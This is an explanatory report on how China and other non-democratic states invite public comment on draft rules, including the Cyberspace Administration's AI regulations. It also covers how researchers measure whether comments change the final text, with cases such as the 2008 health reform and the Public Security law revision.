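# Public input on technology rules in non-democratic states, and what it means for their AI safety commitments

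## How and why non-democratic states ask for public input

Governments in many countries publish draft rules and invite comments before making the rules final, including many governments that run no real risk of losing an election. China publishes drafts of almost all its internet and artificial intelligence (AI) rules. Some of these governments have also made promises about AI safety, at home and to other states. Their rule-making provides some evidence of how credible those promises are, since it is one of the few areas where outsiders can compare what such a government first proposed with what it finally did.

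A non-democratic state is one whose citizens cannot remove its rulers through free and competitive elections. The category includes one-party states such as China, Vietnam and Cuba, monarchies such as Saudi Arabia, and states such as Russia that hold elections the incumbents do not lose. A country's classification can also change. In the announcement of a Stanford lecture, *The Deliberative Turn in Chinese Political Development* (McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, 2013), the political scientist Baogang He grouped Malaysia with China and Cuba as countries where rulers had taken up public deliberation. Five years later, Malaysia's governing coalition lost a general election and left office. Most research on consultation in non-democratic states concerns China, and its findings may not apply to others such as Saudi Arabia or Vietnam.

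### The channels

Consultation means any procedure by which a government asks people outside it for their views before it decides. Its most visible form is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and accepts written comments for a fixed period. In closed-door consultation, officials meet with firms, experts or other agencies of their choosing to discuss a draft, and leave no public record. Many states also keep consultative bodies, which are standing assemblies or committees that advise on policy but cannot bind the rulers. The best-known example is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference.

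Complaint portals let citizens report particular grievances to an agency, which may or may not deal with them. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party-controlled agency that writes most Chinese internet and AI rules, opened a section of its reporting centre in June 2026 for complaints about AI applications, to support an enforcement campaign. Complaints may alert officials to a problem that later becomes the subject of a rule, but people who complain have no draft to comment on, and the process does not itself produce a rule.

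Chinese local governments have tried more ambitious forms of public input. He and Warren (2017), in *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, describe a poll in Wenling, first held in 2005, in which a near-random sample of residents deliberated on the local budget. In Haining, citizen juries examine petitioners' disputes with the authorities. He and Warren judge many of these experiments genuine and substantive, but add that political elites choose the subject and place, and that the discussions are usually local and concern municipal administration or the economy. Ministries handle national technology policy, and they usually take input through published drafts and private meetings.

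### The legal basis in China

Chinese legislation has several tiers, and the procedure depends on the tier. Laws come from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or from its Standing Committee. In April 2026, the Standing Committee published six draft laws for 30 days of comment (LexisNexis, *NPC Standing Committee Seeks Comments on Law on State-owned Assets of Enterprises*, 2026). Administrative regulations rank just below laws and can be identified by the Premier's signature on the order that issues them on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet (NPC Observer, *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures*, 2025). Ministries and agencies of similar rank issue departmental rules, with titles such as "measures" or "provisions". Most of China's AI-specific regulation so far consists of departmental rules from the CAC.

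In China, the right to take part in lawmaking rests on the Legislation Law, which the legislature adopted in March 2000 and amended in 2015 and 2023 (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国立法法*, 2023, the current text). Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, explains that the law set out a broad principle of participation "through various channels" (*China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, The Regulatory Review). The State Council added the details in 2001 in two sets of procedures, one for its own regulations and one for ministry and local government rules. It revised both in December 2017, effective 1 May 2018, so that drafts would normally be published for comment, generally for at least 30 days. The revisions also wrote a role for the Communist Party into the process, which Horsley found unexpected and disturbing.

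The State Council has since replaced the procedure for its own regulations. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that the new version took effect on 1 July 2026 and includes a fast track for urgent and uncontroversial regulations. In Zhang (2026), a *People's Daily* interview, the Ministry of Justice says the new text explicitly affirms Party leadership and includes an instruction for drafters to seek the views of companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce as well as citizens. Ministry rules, including the CAC's, follow a separate procedure.

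### A ministry rule from plan to final text

Officially, a rule starts as an entry in a ministry's annual plan. An office inside the ministry applies to draft the rule, explaining why it is necessary and what it would do. The ministry's legal office weighs the applications and compiles the plan, which the ministry approves and publishes. The ministry may ask the public to suggest projects but is not required to.

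Matt Sheehan's 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment found that China's first AI regulations began with the CAC submitting its chosen issues to the Party's Central Committee. Once the Committee approved an issue, the CAC drafted the regulation, often with help from scholars at think tanks attached to other ministries. Outsiders can influence the rules even at this early stage. While officials were working out how to regulate deepfakes, the technology company Tencent popularised the blander phrase "deep synthesis", which the final regulation used.

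The drafting unit must also consult other ministries whose work the rule affects. If a subject falls within the powers of two or more departments, and conditions are not yet right for a State Council regulation, those departments must make the rule jointly. Under Article 9 of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), a rule that one of them issues alone is void. An agency that shares authority over a subject therefore needs the other departments' signatures, which gives them some leverage over the text.

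The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which revised the procedure and reprinted it in full, sets out the remaining steps. Under Article 15, the drafting unit next publishes the draft with an explanation, unless the law requires secrecy, and accepts comments for "generally" no fewer than 30 days. The article gives no examples of what would justify a shorter period. If a draft heavily affects people's rights or sharply divides opinion, and a hearing is needed, the unit must hold one in public, announce it 30 days ahead and keep a transcript.

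After the comment period, the draft goes to the ministry's legal office. Reviewers there check that it follows the Party's line, reflects "core socialist values" and is consistent with other rules. They also check whether the drafters dealt properly with outside opinions on the main issues, and they can send back a draft that skipped the required public comment. They may publish the text a second time. If agencies disagree, the legal office tries to mediate, and if that fails, the dispute goes to the ministry's leaders. The leaders then meet to decide on the draft. The legal office makes the last changes, the minister signs, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

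It is less clear when Party approval comes in this sequence. Article 4 requires drafters to report rules that support laws on political matters to the Central Committee or the Party committee at their own level, and rules on major economic and social matters to the Party committee at their own level. They must report "in a timely manner," but the article doesn't specify a stage. Horsley nonetheless reads the 2017 revision as writing Party approval into state law, because unpublished Party instructions reportedly already required Party bodies to deliberate on such drafts first. In the AI cases that Sheehan traced, the Party had approved the subject before the public saw a text, so commenters could still argue over how to regulate it but had little room to argue over whether to.

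In a notice dated 27 December 2025, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sought public comment on draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Comments closed on 25 January 2026, giving the public 30 days, counting both the first and the last. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that the CAC and four other departments issued the final version on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. The other four departments signed only the final version, which matches Sheehan's account that the CAC drafts rules and then brings in other agencies to secure their support and their help with enforcement.

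### Sending a comment to the CAC

According to *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026), anyone, including companies and foreign firms, can comment on a CAC draft by email or letter to the responsible office. If the draft counts as legislation, they can also comment through the Ministry of Justice's online portal. The agency has no established procedure for discussing a comment with its sender, and there is usually only one round of comments. The CAC also regularly holds closed-door meetings with selected participants, usually outside the public comment period.

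The CAC never publishes the comments it receives. The 2017 procedure also does not require a ministry to tell the public what it did with them. Horsley called this omission "particularly disappointing", since drafters already have to write an explanation for their own reviewers. Outsiders can read the draft and the final rule, but they have to guess what the comments said and how the ministry handled them.

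The CAC follows administrative law when it regulates under its state name, but it is also a Party institution under the Central Propaganda Department. Since the 2018 reforms, it has opened virtually all new regulatory documents issued under its state name for comment, including a lower class of documents for which the State Council's requirements are looser. Brussee found that it has never done so for documents issued under its Party name. The claim that China consults on almost all its AI rules is therefore true of state rules, but it does not cover the Party's own instructions.

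### How this compares with the United States

Notice and comment has been standard for American federal agencies since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and takes comments through a central website, Regulations.gov. Steven Balla and Zhoudan Xie compared American and Chinese consultations for the GW Regulatory Studies Center and found smaller differences than one might expect. American comment periods averaged 39 days. Those at China's Ministry of Commerce averaged 22 days between 2002 and 2016, but had reached 30 by 2013. Few people comment in either country. Most consultations by the Ministry of Commerce and the Guangzhou city government drew fewer than ten comments, while a study of 463 American transport rulemakings found a median of 13.

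The comparison makes China look somewhat better than it is, because Balla and Xie chose those two bodies as the country's best performers. Even so, they found a wide gap in openness. American agencies generally post the comments they receive, including scans of paper letters. An earlier survey of more than a hundred Chinese ministry and local government websites found that very few did so. American courts also expect an agency to answer the significant comments, and can strike down a rule if it does not. In China, Horsley notes, the public cannot challenge a regulation in court, and it was unclear in 2018 whether anyone could sue over a missed comment period.

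The United States also makes exceptions to public comment, and these have grown. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 directed agencies to repeal, without notice and comment, regulations that are unlawful on their face. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) that a later push to speed up deregulation could reduce public participation further.

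### Why rulers ask

Scholars use the term "consultative authoritarianism" for a government that regularly seeks outside views but keeps every decision for itself. Jessica Teets brought the term into wide use with a 2013 article on Chinese civil society, which describes a state that lets independent groups grow while developing less direct ways of controlling them. Baogang He and Mark Warren prefer "authoritarian deliberation". *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren 2011) defines it as concentrated power combined with influence through discussion. In their account, an official who holds all the authority may still change course on hearing a good argument, but the person who made the argument gains no right to a hearing next time.

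Rulers have several reasons to ask for public input, and the simplest is that they lack knowledge they need. He and Warren argue that command works badly in a complex market society, where that knowledge is scattered among people with no duty to supply it. AI is an extreme case. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, when CAC officials first met companies to review their algorithm filings, the officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors.

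The Party also seeks public input to build legitimacy for its leadership, a purpose it stated openly in a 2015 Central Committee document on "consultative democracy". Survey evidence that consultation has this effect is limited. In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, Truex (2017) showed randomly chosen respondents the NPC's online participation portals. This made them more satisfied with the regime and more inclined to think the government responsive, but only if they were less educated and politically excluded. The people most likely to write a detailed comment on an AI rule probably belong to neither group, so the study gives little reason to think the CAC can win over engineers and lawyers by inviting comments.

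A government also needs the people who will carry out its policy. A hospital or a platform company that thinks a rule unworkable can follow it badly, and it costs less to learn of the objection while the text is still a draft. Kornreich, in *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, studied public comments on China's health reform plan of 2008 and concluded that officials paid more heed to front-line implementers than to other groups because they wanted implementation to go smoothly. (Whether comments change rules more generally is a separate and much-disputed question.)

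Beijing also depends on distant local officials whose interests differ from its own and who control much of what it hears, but residents see what those officials do. Brussee, summarising earlier research, lists closer alignment between central and local interests among the benefits of consultation. Some local forums come close to open inspection. In Haining, for example, jurors may vote on whether a government body has done its job adequately.

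Consultation can also break deadlocks inside the state. When ministries fight over authority, an agency that is losing can gain from inviting outside opinion. Earlier work on the health reform, which Brussee cites, found that Chinese agencies used consultation this way. The CAC has had its own disputes with the Ministry of Public Security over online content and data. Outsiders see only that the text has changed, so they cannot tell whether the concession was to the public or to another ministry.

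A single consultation can have all of these motives, and researchers mostly infer them from behaviour, so the evidence for any one motive is seldom clear. In the studies that Brussee reviews, some Chinese authorities consulted when they were unsure of support for a project but not when support was certain. Some localities consulted to repair a failed policy, and others mainly to improve their image. A government that wants information has to read the comments, but one that wants only legitimacy can gain some of it by inviting comments, even if it leaves the draft unchanged.

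## What it means for public input to change a rule

People who say that a government "listened" to public comments may mean that it read them, replied to them, agreed with them or rewrote the rule. A government can do the first three and leave the rule unchanged, or rewrite the rule without replying to anybody. Researchers have measured several of these responses, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

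### Heard, answered and agreed with

Being heard means an official with some say over the text has read and considered the comment. Outsiders can rarely observe this, and even someone who emails the CAC about a draft may never learn whether anyone opened the message.

Whether a government answers comments is easier to observe than whether the comments change a rule. Political scientists use the term procedural responsiveness for whether a government replies to comments and how quickly. *Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) measured it for Chinese ministries and local governments by checking whether they had posted a reply and, if so, how many days after the comment period closed. A quick reply does not prove that anyone considered the comments. A few replies in the study were posted before the comment period ended, by as much as 14 days.

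Substantive responsiveness is how far officials' replies agree with the comments and give reasons. Balla and colleagues rated replies on a scale from disagreement with every comment to agreement with all of them, and noted whether officials explained their position. One of their examples is a 2019 reply from China's Ministry of Transport about draft safety rules for inland rivers. The ministry had received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, which leaves one unaccounted for. It named the main topics but did not identify the 53 comments it planned to adopt, so readers could not check whether any of them mattered.

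Even a specific reply can be hard to interpret. A commenter on an education reform in Jiangsu province asked the government to promise to "steadily advance" changes to the examination system. The education bureau answered "Agree to adopt" but said it would write "actively and prudently advance", which includes a cautious adverb but is not the wording the commenter requested.

Policy change means any difference between the published draft and the final rule, whatever caused it. Balla and colleagues did not compare drafts with final texts, and they warn that the agreeable replies they found could be "window dressing". In the United States, a study by Love, summarised in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no responsive change to the text. That is not necessarily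 a failure, since an agency may cite a comment to explain why it disagrees, but it means that the number of replies is a poor measure of the number of changes.

### The counterfactual test

Public comments changed a rule only if the government would have issued a different rule without them. The final text can closely resemble the comments even if they had no influence, because the government might have issued the same rule anyway. Researchers can't observe what the government would have done without comments on a given rule, so they have to estimate it from other evidence.

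A match between what a group wanted and what it got is weak evidence that its input changed the rule. In *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, but the problem is general. If a government already wants a strong AI industry, it may give AI companies what they ask for without considering their input.

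An unchanged draft is also weak evidence that nobody had influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group may fail to improve a text but still stop its opponents from making it worse. Groups can also influence a rule before the draft is published. Comparing China's draft deepfake rule with the final one would miss Tencent's influence on the phrase "deep synthesis", which was already in the draft.

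The test can give an awkward result when officials hear the same demand more than once. Suppose a company makes the same objection in a public comment and in a private meeting, and either would have been enough to change the rule. The rule would still have changed without the comment, so the comment fails the test even if an official read it and found it convincing. The meeting fails for the same reason. We can fairly say that the company had influence, but not that the public consultation made the difference.

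### Other reasons a draft changes

The most obvious alternative explanation in China is that another ministry objected, since the departments that have to co-sign a rule may still be arguing about it during public comment. Brussee found that CAC rules with more signatories tended to change more between draft and final text, which fits. This bargaining should leave some traces, such as a new signatory or an article that moves a task from one agency to another. But a ministry can also object for the same reasons as the public, and then the text won't show whose objection led to the change.

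Firms may have lobbied in private. Libgober's *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (2020) describes closed meetings and public comments as two routes to the same American regulators, and finds that regulated firms use both more than other groups do. The routes are harder to separate in China. Brussee cautions that closed-door negotiations may continue during the comment period, so not every change can be attributed to comments. He adds that his conclusions about public consultation do not extend to private meetings, which could matter more.

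A rule may also change because of something that happens in the months between the draft and the final version, such as an accident, a trade dispute or a new product from a foreign competitor. *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, a study of several Chinese cases, treats such events as a major force behind policy change and describes the influence of people outside the state as sporadic and tied to particular incidents. Comments often raise the same event that alarmed officials, so they seem to have influenced the change whether or not they did.

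The most cynical possibility is that the agency wrote a harsh draft so that it could soften it later. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro suggests that American agencies may "over-propose" in order to look responsive when the outcry comes, and may also look for concessions that leave the heart of the rule alone. He offers this as one possible reading of his results and does not show that it happened. The tactic is even harder to detect in China, because outsiders do not see the internal versions that came before the published draft. A single retreat is weak evidence of it, but an agency that repeatedly opened with severe drafts and retreated to much the same position would invite suspicion.

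Several of these explanations can fit the same rule. The CAC loosened its 2023 rule on generative AI considerably after taking comments. By then seven agencies were signing it, companies wanted lighter requirements, and Chinese leaders were worried about falling behind the United States. The comments may have been decisive, but the order of events does not prove that they were.

### Measuring the difference between two texts

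Before asking why a rule changed, researchers need to know how much it changed. Reading every pair of texts closely takes a long time, so many researchers use software to compare the words. Brussee used two standard measures, Jaccard similarity and cosine similarity. Both run from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1. A low score means a lot of change.

Take a draft that uses word A twice and word B once, and a final text that uses A, B and C once each.

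| Word | Times in the draft | Times in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Here A and B appear in both, and A, B and C appear in at least one, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

Cosine similarity uses the counts. It treats each column of the table as an arrow, (2, 1, 0) for the draft and (1, 1, 1) for the final text, and measures the angle between them. The calculation multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, which gives (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 3. It then divides this sum by the product of the arrows' lengths, which are √(2² + 1² + 0²) = √5 and √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3. The score is 3/(√5 × √3), or 0.77.

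The scores differ because Jaccard similarity depends only on which words appear in each text, while cosine similarity depends on the proportions in which they appear. If the final text were A and B, the drafters would have cut a third of the draft, but the Jaccard score would still be 1. The cosine score would fall to 0.95. A change in length alone affects neither measure. A final text twice as long as the draft, with every word used twice as often, would score 1 on both.

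Neither measure takes account of word order, so "the agency may inspect the company" and "the company may inspect the agency" get perfect scores when compared, even though they give the power to inspect to different parties. The scores also stay the same if the draft and the final text are swapped, so a rule that became much stricter can score exactly like one that became much looser.

The scores don't measure how important a change is either. If a draft uses 200 different words and the final version adds one more, the Jaccard score is 200/201, or 0.995, even if the new word is a "not" that cancels the main duty. If "not" already appeared elsewhere in the draft, the score would stay at 1. Drafters can also lower the score by tidying the wording throughout, without changing anyone's obligations.

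More elaborate software helps only up to a point. *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts* (2024) tested several methods on regional trade agreements, using puzzles set by experts. Methods that compress the texts before comparing them were better than simple word counts at judging whether two articles were alike, but they often misidentified where an article came from. Plain Jaccard similarity with a low threshold was enough to solve the tricky cases.

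Requests to delete text are also hard to match to results. In *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, Rodilla Lázaro and Casas study about 93,000 amendments in the Spanish parliament and note that existing methods cannot measure the success of an amendment that only names the article to delete. A public comment that reads "remove Article 7" poses the same problem, because if it succeeds, the rule contains no matching words. The paper uses language models to get around this and checks the results against more than 5,000 hand-coded amendments.

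Someone or something has to interpret the text to judge the direction and importance of a change. Shapiro sorted 708 issues that commenters raised about 12 major American rules. Agencies agreed with 54 per cent of requests for clarification but only 38 per cent of requests for a change of substance, and a word count would not clearly separate the two. Libgober used share-price movements in the hours after regulators announced a rule. These measure whether a change helped a firm and by how much, but only for listed firms and only as investors saw it.

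Where comments are public, researchers can compare them with both the proposed and final rules. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 sets, each containing an American comment, a proposed provision and the final provision. In 13.8 per cent of sets, the final text adopted specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In 15.8 per cent, the agency addressed the concern in its own words. In 35.0 per cent, the comment and final text shared only a topic, and in 35.4 per cent the agency rejected the suggestion. A human annotator confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of borrowed phrasing. Borrowed phrasing is much better evidence that a comment changed a rule than a low similarity score is, though the agency could have heard the same phrase in a meeting. Without the comments, nobody outside the CAC could repeat this analysis on its rules.

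### Three hard cases

Suppose an economic ministry dislikes a security agency's draft rule and is losing the argument. Members of the public then submit comments with the same objection, the ministry circulates them, and the agency gives way and changes the rule. If the ministry would otherwise have lost, the comments pass the counterfactual test, even if neither side was especially interested in the public. But the commenters won because they had an ally inside the state, and the same comments might have achieved nothing without one. Such a case would be evidence that public input can have influence, but much weaker evidence that the government responds to the public as such.

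If the agency issues the rule exactly as drafted but tells its inspectors to go easy on the articles that commenters attacked, there has been no policy change, and both similarity scores are 1. The commenters have still got a good part of what they wanted. Dür counts the implementation of decisions among the stages at which groups can exert influence, so it would be wrong to say that the comments failed. Softer enforcement is better treated as a separate outcome, because the agency can reverse it without publishing anything and because it needs different evidence, such as records of fines and inspections. A new rule has no earlier enforcement record to compare with, so what looks like leniency may just be a slow start.

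The agency might instead withdraw the draft altogether. A study that compares drafts with final rules will miss these cases, because there is no final rule to compare. Brussee found 33 CAC drafts but could compare only 25, because the agency had not finalised the other eight when he did the research. Some of the eight may have been merely slow. Brussee thinks that agencies rarely abandon a rule completely after public feedback, but the cases where they do could include the comments' largest effects, so withdrawal is another outcome to record separately. It is not always a victory for the public, since some commenters may have wanted a stronger rule.

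### What counts as good evidence

Comparing a draft with the final text shows whether a rule changed, and a careful reader can usually tell whether it became stricter or looser, and for whom. To claim that the rule moved towards what commenters wanted, a researcher also has to know what they asked for before the final text came out. This is sometimes possible even in China. Brussee reports that Chinese experts published criticisms of the generative AI draft that they also sent to the CAC, so outsiders can see some of what commenters asked for.

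To claim that comments caused a change, a researcher needs some sign that officials used them and some reason to doubt that a ministry, a private meeting, an outside event or a tactical first draft would have produced the same result. Dür reviews three ways to look for influence. Researchers can trace the steps from a demand to a decision, but gaps in the records tend to make influence look smaller than it was. They can compare outcomes with what each group wanted, but this tends to make influence look larger because it gives groups credit for coincidences. Or they can ask participants who was influential, which measures reputation and invites tactical boasting or modesty. Dür recommends combining methods but admits that it is not obvious what to do when their results conflict.

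For CAC rules, the evidence will usually show that a rule changed after consultation. It will sometimes show that the rule changed in the direction known commenters wanted, but only rarely that it changed because of them. American dockets make it much easier to establish what people asked for, but private lobbying makes it hard to tell why American rules changed, too.

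## Do public comments change policy? Evidence across policy fields

Most research on consultation in China measures things like how many drafts a ministry publishes or whether it replies to comments, rather than whether policy changes. Outside internet policy, the best attempt to connect comments with changes in a draft covers only the health care overhaul that the central government proposed in 2008.

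### The health-care reform of 2008

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, posted the plan on its website and received 27,899 comments. The government then published a revised draft. In *Authoritarian responsiveness* (2019), Kornreich tested whether a random sample of 2 per cent of the comments, or about 560, predicted the revisions. He controlled for media content and the preferences of the bureaucracy, because newspapers and ministries also had views on the reform.

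Kornreich found that comments affected the revisions. According to Balla and colleagues' summary, the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments called for the change. His abstract does not give the size of the effect, and scholars who cite the study tend to report only its direction. La Vie des idées (2026), a French online review, describes the room for influence he found as narrow but real.

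Even that estimate is rough, because about 560 comments on a plan for the whole health system cannot leave many for each provision. Researchers can also control only for the preferences that ministries revealed, so a few changes that officials decided in private may still look like responses to the public.

The health reform, which provides the strongest evidence that comments change Chinese policy, was also an unusually favourable case for commenters because the central government had no unified position on it. Ministries disagreed about its direction, and Duckett and Langer note that Chinese journalists said they had a free hand to report on it. In his dissertation, *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, Kornreich compared the health reform with a 2010 education reform and argued that the breadth of expert consultation depends on how fiercely agencies are competing. He found that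 in most cases officials recruit advisers who think alike and tell them to write a single plan.

### Replies from sixteen bodies

To get beyond famous cases, Balla and colleagues audited the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 provincial and city governments in the summer of 2020. Only 16 of these 58 bodies posted both the comments they received, in full or in summary, and their replies. All 1,233 consultations in the study, from 2004 to 2020, come from those 16.

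Even these bodies replied publicly in only 599 consultations, or 49 per cent. In the rest, they did not disclose whether anyone had commented. When they took a position on the comments in a reply, they agreed with all or most of them 72 per cent of the time. Agreement was much less common for individual comments. Seven local governments published specific replies to 653 comments. In the 594 replies that took a position, officials agreed with 40 per cent of comments, disagreed with 49 per cent and partly agreed with the rest.

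The two figures come from different sets of bodies, which may explain some of the gap. Officials writing a summary reply can also choose which opinions to mention. The Ministry of Transport gave actual totals in its reply on inland river safety, and it planned to adopt 24 per cent of the comments, which is closer to the lower figure.

Balla and colleagues conclude that local governments were more responsive than central ministries. Ministries took 42 days longer to reply on average, wrote much shorter replies and were less likely to agree with commenters. The researchers could not test whether local governments replied more often, because every ministry consultation with complete data had a reply. The study included only two central bodies, the Ministry of Transport and the People's Bank of China (the central bank), because the other 24 ministries had published too little. The habits of one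 or two offices could therefore account for the whole difference.

Longer comments received longer replies, which were more likely to give reasons. Replies to critical comments were about 30 characters longer than replies to favourable ones, and officials were far more likely to explain themselves but less likely to agree. The finding on critical comments is based on only about 22 of them, or 4 per cent of the 560 comments whose tone the researchers could classify.

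Some findings fit poorly with the idea that agencies consult the public to learn. Commenters who cited professional expertise or personal experience fared no better than others. Those who recommended specific revisions received shorter replies and less agreement, even though specific proposals should be more useful to drafters than general approval. Agencies may find it easier to agree with comments that don't request a specific change.

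Each additional comment raised the odds of a public reply by about 4 per cent, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. More comments did not make officials more likely to agree. Balla and colleagues suggest that some consultations in China work as a safety valve, where people "blow off steam" and the government acknowledges them without giving way. They add that research on the United States has also found that comments, more often than not, do not lead to major changes in the final rule.

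### More drafts, few commenters

China's government bodies have become much more willing to publish policy drafts, but public participation has not kept pace. Balla and Xie (2020), in *Online Consultation and the Institutionalization of Transparency and Participation in Chinese Policymaking*, studied hundreds of drafts from the Ministry of Commerce and the Guangzhou city government, and thousands of comments on them. Both bodies had made publication routine, but participation had not consistently increased. They were among the country's leaders in online consultation, so other agencies probably had even less success attracting commenters.

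The same two researchers also studied whether consultation survived the centralisation of power under Xi Jinping. For *Diffusion or Abandonment?* (Balla and Xie 2021), they audited the websites of 24 ministries and 31 provincial governments in 2014 and 2021. They had some reason to expect a decline, because Chinese officials earn promotion partly by launching their own reforms and often drop their predecessors' reforms.

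| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries inviting comments online (of 24) | 15 | 19 |
| Provincial governments inviting comments online (of 31) | 21 | 29 |
| Bodies disclosing what commenters said | 7 | 19 |
| Average consultations per body per month | 0.79 | 2.05 |

Fifteen bodies started inviting comments between the audits and only three stopped. Two of those three were the Ministry of Public Security and the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, which deal with some of the most politically sensitive subjects in China. Ministries contributed nothing to the growth in disclosure, as the number that revealed what commenters had said was three in both 2014 and 2021.

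The audits count web pages and do not show whether anyone acted on the comments. An agency can publish more drafts while paying less attention to the responses, so the audits are compatible with the more pessimistic findings of CEIAS's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019). This review of research on Chinese responsiveness covers replies on government portals and reactions to protest and social media outcry. It finds signs that responsiveness has declined as power has moved to the centre.

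A government may have a reason to invite public comments even if it doesn't read them. In Truex's survey experiment, *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, merely seeing the participation portals of China's legislature improved some people's view of the regime, though this benefit is limited.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own administration, and its voters cannot choose their chief executive in a free election. In *Transparency, participation, and responsiveness in Hong Kong consultative policymaking*, Balla, Chen and Yeung (2025) collected all 517 consultations they could find on the government's portal from 1997 to 2021. Comment periods averaged 73 days. Among the consultations for which officials published information on public forums, nearly three-quarters included at least one.

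Consultations drew an average of 3,648 comments where the total is known. A few very large ones, including one with 139,000 comments, inflate that average, but more than a fifth drew over 1,000. A typical proposal in the European Union attracts three comments. In the 97 consultations where the researchers could identify every commenter, businesses submitted 38 per cent of comments on average, so they did not dominate.

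The government disclosed much less afterwards. The researchers found a document reporting the results for only 58 per cent of consultations. Two-thirds of those documents included a response to the comments, nearly always in general terms, and only three addressed individual comments.

Balla, Chen and Yeung expected consultation to deteriorate as Beijing tightened its control, but found no decline, either over the whole period or under any single chief executive. Their data end in 2021, about a year after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, so they offer little evidence about later years. The study also measured only procedure and did not compare proposals with final policies. Hong Kong shows that a government without competitive elections can attract many comments for a quarter of a century while often failing to tell people what it did with them.

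### Charities and the Charity Law

Submitted comments may be the least important part of a comment period. In *Listening and Learning*, Teets studies China's Charity Law, which governs how charities register and raise money. The legislature passed it in 2016 and revised it in 2023. Officials are normally wary of organised advocacy, but groups can legitimately press their views while a draft is open for comment. Teets calls this a "policy window", during which groups submit comments online, meet officials who invite them, hold conferences that produce written reports, and publicise their views in the media.

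She interviewed people at five civil society organisations and research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. They generally thought private meetings were the most effective channel, followed by conference reports. Friends of Nature, a well-connected organisation, often learned from the legislature or officials what had happened to its recommendations. Smaller groups had to check the next draft for changes. Interviewees thought online comments worked only when very many people made the same point.

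When that happened, the law did not necessarily become looser. Scandals over online appeals for help with medical bills prompted many comments, and a representative of the Ginkgo Foundation believed that one of these scandals had made the second draft more conservative. The revised law requires people who raise money this way to authenticate their claims.

The study's best evidence of influence comes from the China Foundation Forum, a network of foundations, which found that the second draft included two articles taken almost unchanged from its own report. It is unclear which channel worked, because the forum submitted comments through the legislature's website, circulated its conference reports and often attended private meetings.

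Teets also counted how often topics appeared in successive drafts and in the reports of expert meetings. The drafts devoted more space to public fundraising as experts pressed for easier access to it, and the final law allows charities to apply for it after one year of registration instead of two. Charitable trusts became less prominent once experts stopped discussing them. These patterns suggest that experts influenced the law, but experts also followed the government, taking up the question of which level of government should supervise charities after officials had made it a priority. Word counts cannot show who influenced whom, and Teets acknowledges that she could not measure the effect of private meetings.

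A representative of the Forum doubted that either numbers or reputation mattered most. He said officials would reject a suggestion that was "too advanced for the times", however many people backed it. He thought advocates could influence only choices the government was already willing to consider.

### The Public Security law

A striking recent case is a draft revision of China's Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers minor offences and lets the police fine or detain people without a prosecutor or a court. The disputed Article 34 would have punished people for wearing clothing or symbols in public, or spreading speech, that was "detrimental to the spirit of the Chinese people" and harmful to national feelings. The penalties included five to ten days' detention. Lawyers warned that the police could interpret such phrases however they liked.

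The NPC took comments throughout September 2023. *The Practice of Open-Door Legislation Must Continue* (2023), an editorial in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that more than 99,000 people submitted over 126,000 suggestions, including more than 70,000 in eight days. The median draft law in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao 2025) drew 322 commenters. A committee of the legislature praised the September response as "active and orderly participation".

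The legislature dropped the disputed phrases from its second draft in June 2024 and left them out of the law it passed in June 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text instead punishes people who publicly wear clothing or symbols that promote or glorify wars of aggression, or who force others to wear them. It also covers speech and images of that kind. The offence remains, but it is much narrower and leaves the police less room for interpretation.

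This is good evidence that the law moved in the direction critics wanted, but weaker evidence that the 99,000 commenters caused the change. The NPC publishes the number of comments but not their contents, so outsiders cannot count how many concerned Article 34. Legal experts were also publicly criticizing the same wording, and officials may have had their own doubts. Still, the controversy was exceptionally large, the objection was specific, and the legislature removed the phrases at issue, so the public's influence is more plausible here than in most Chinese cases.

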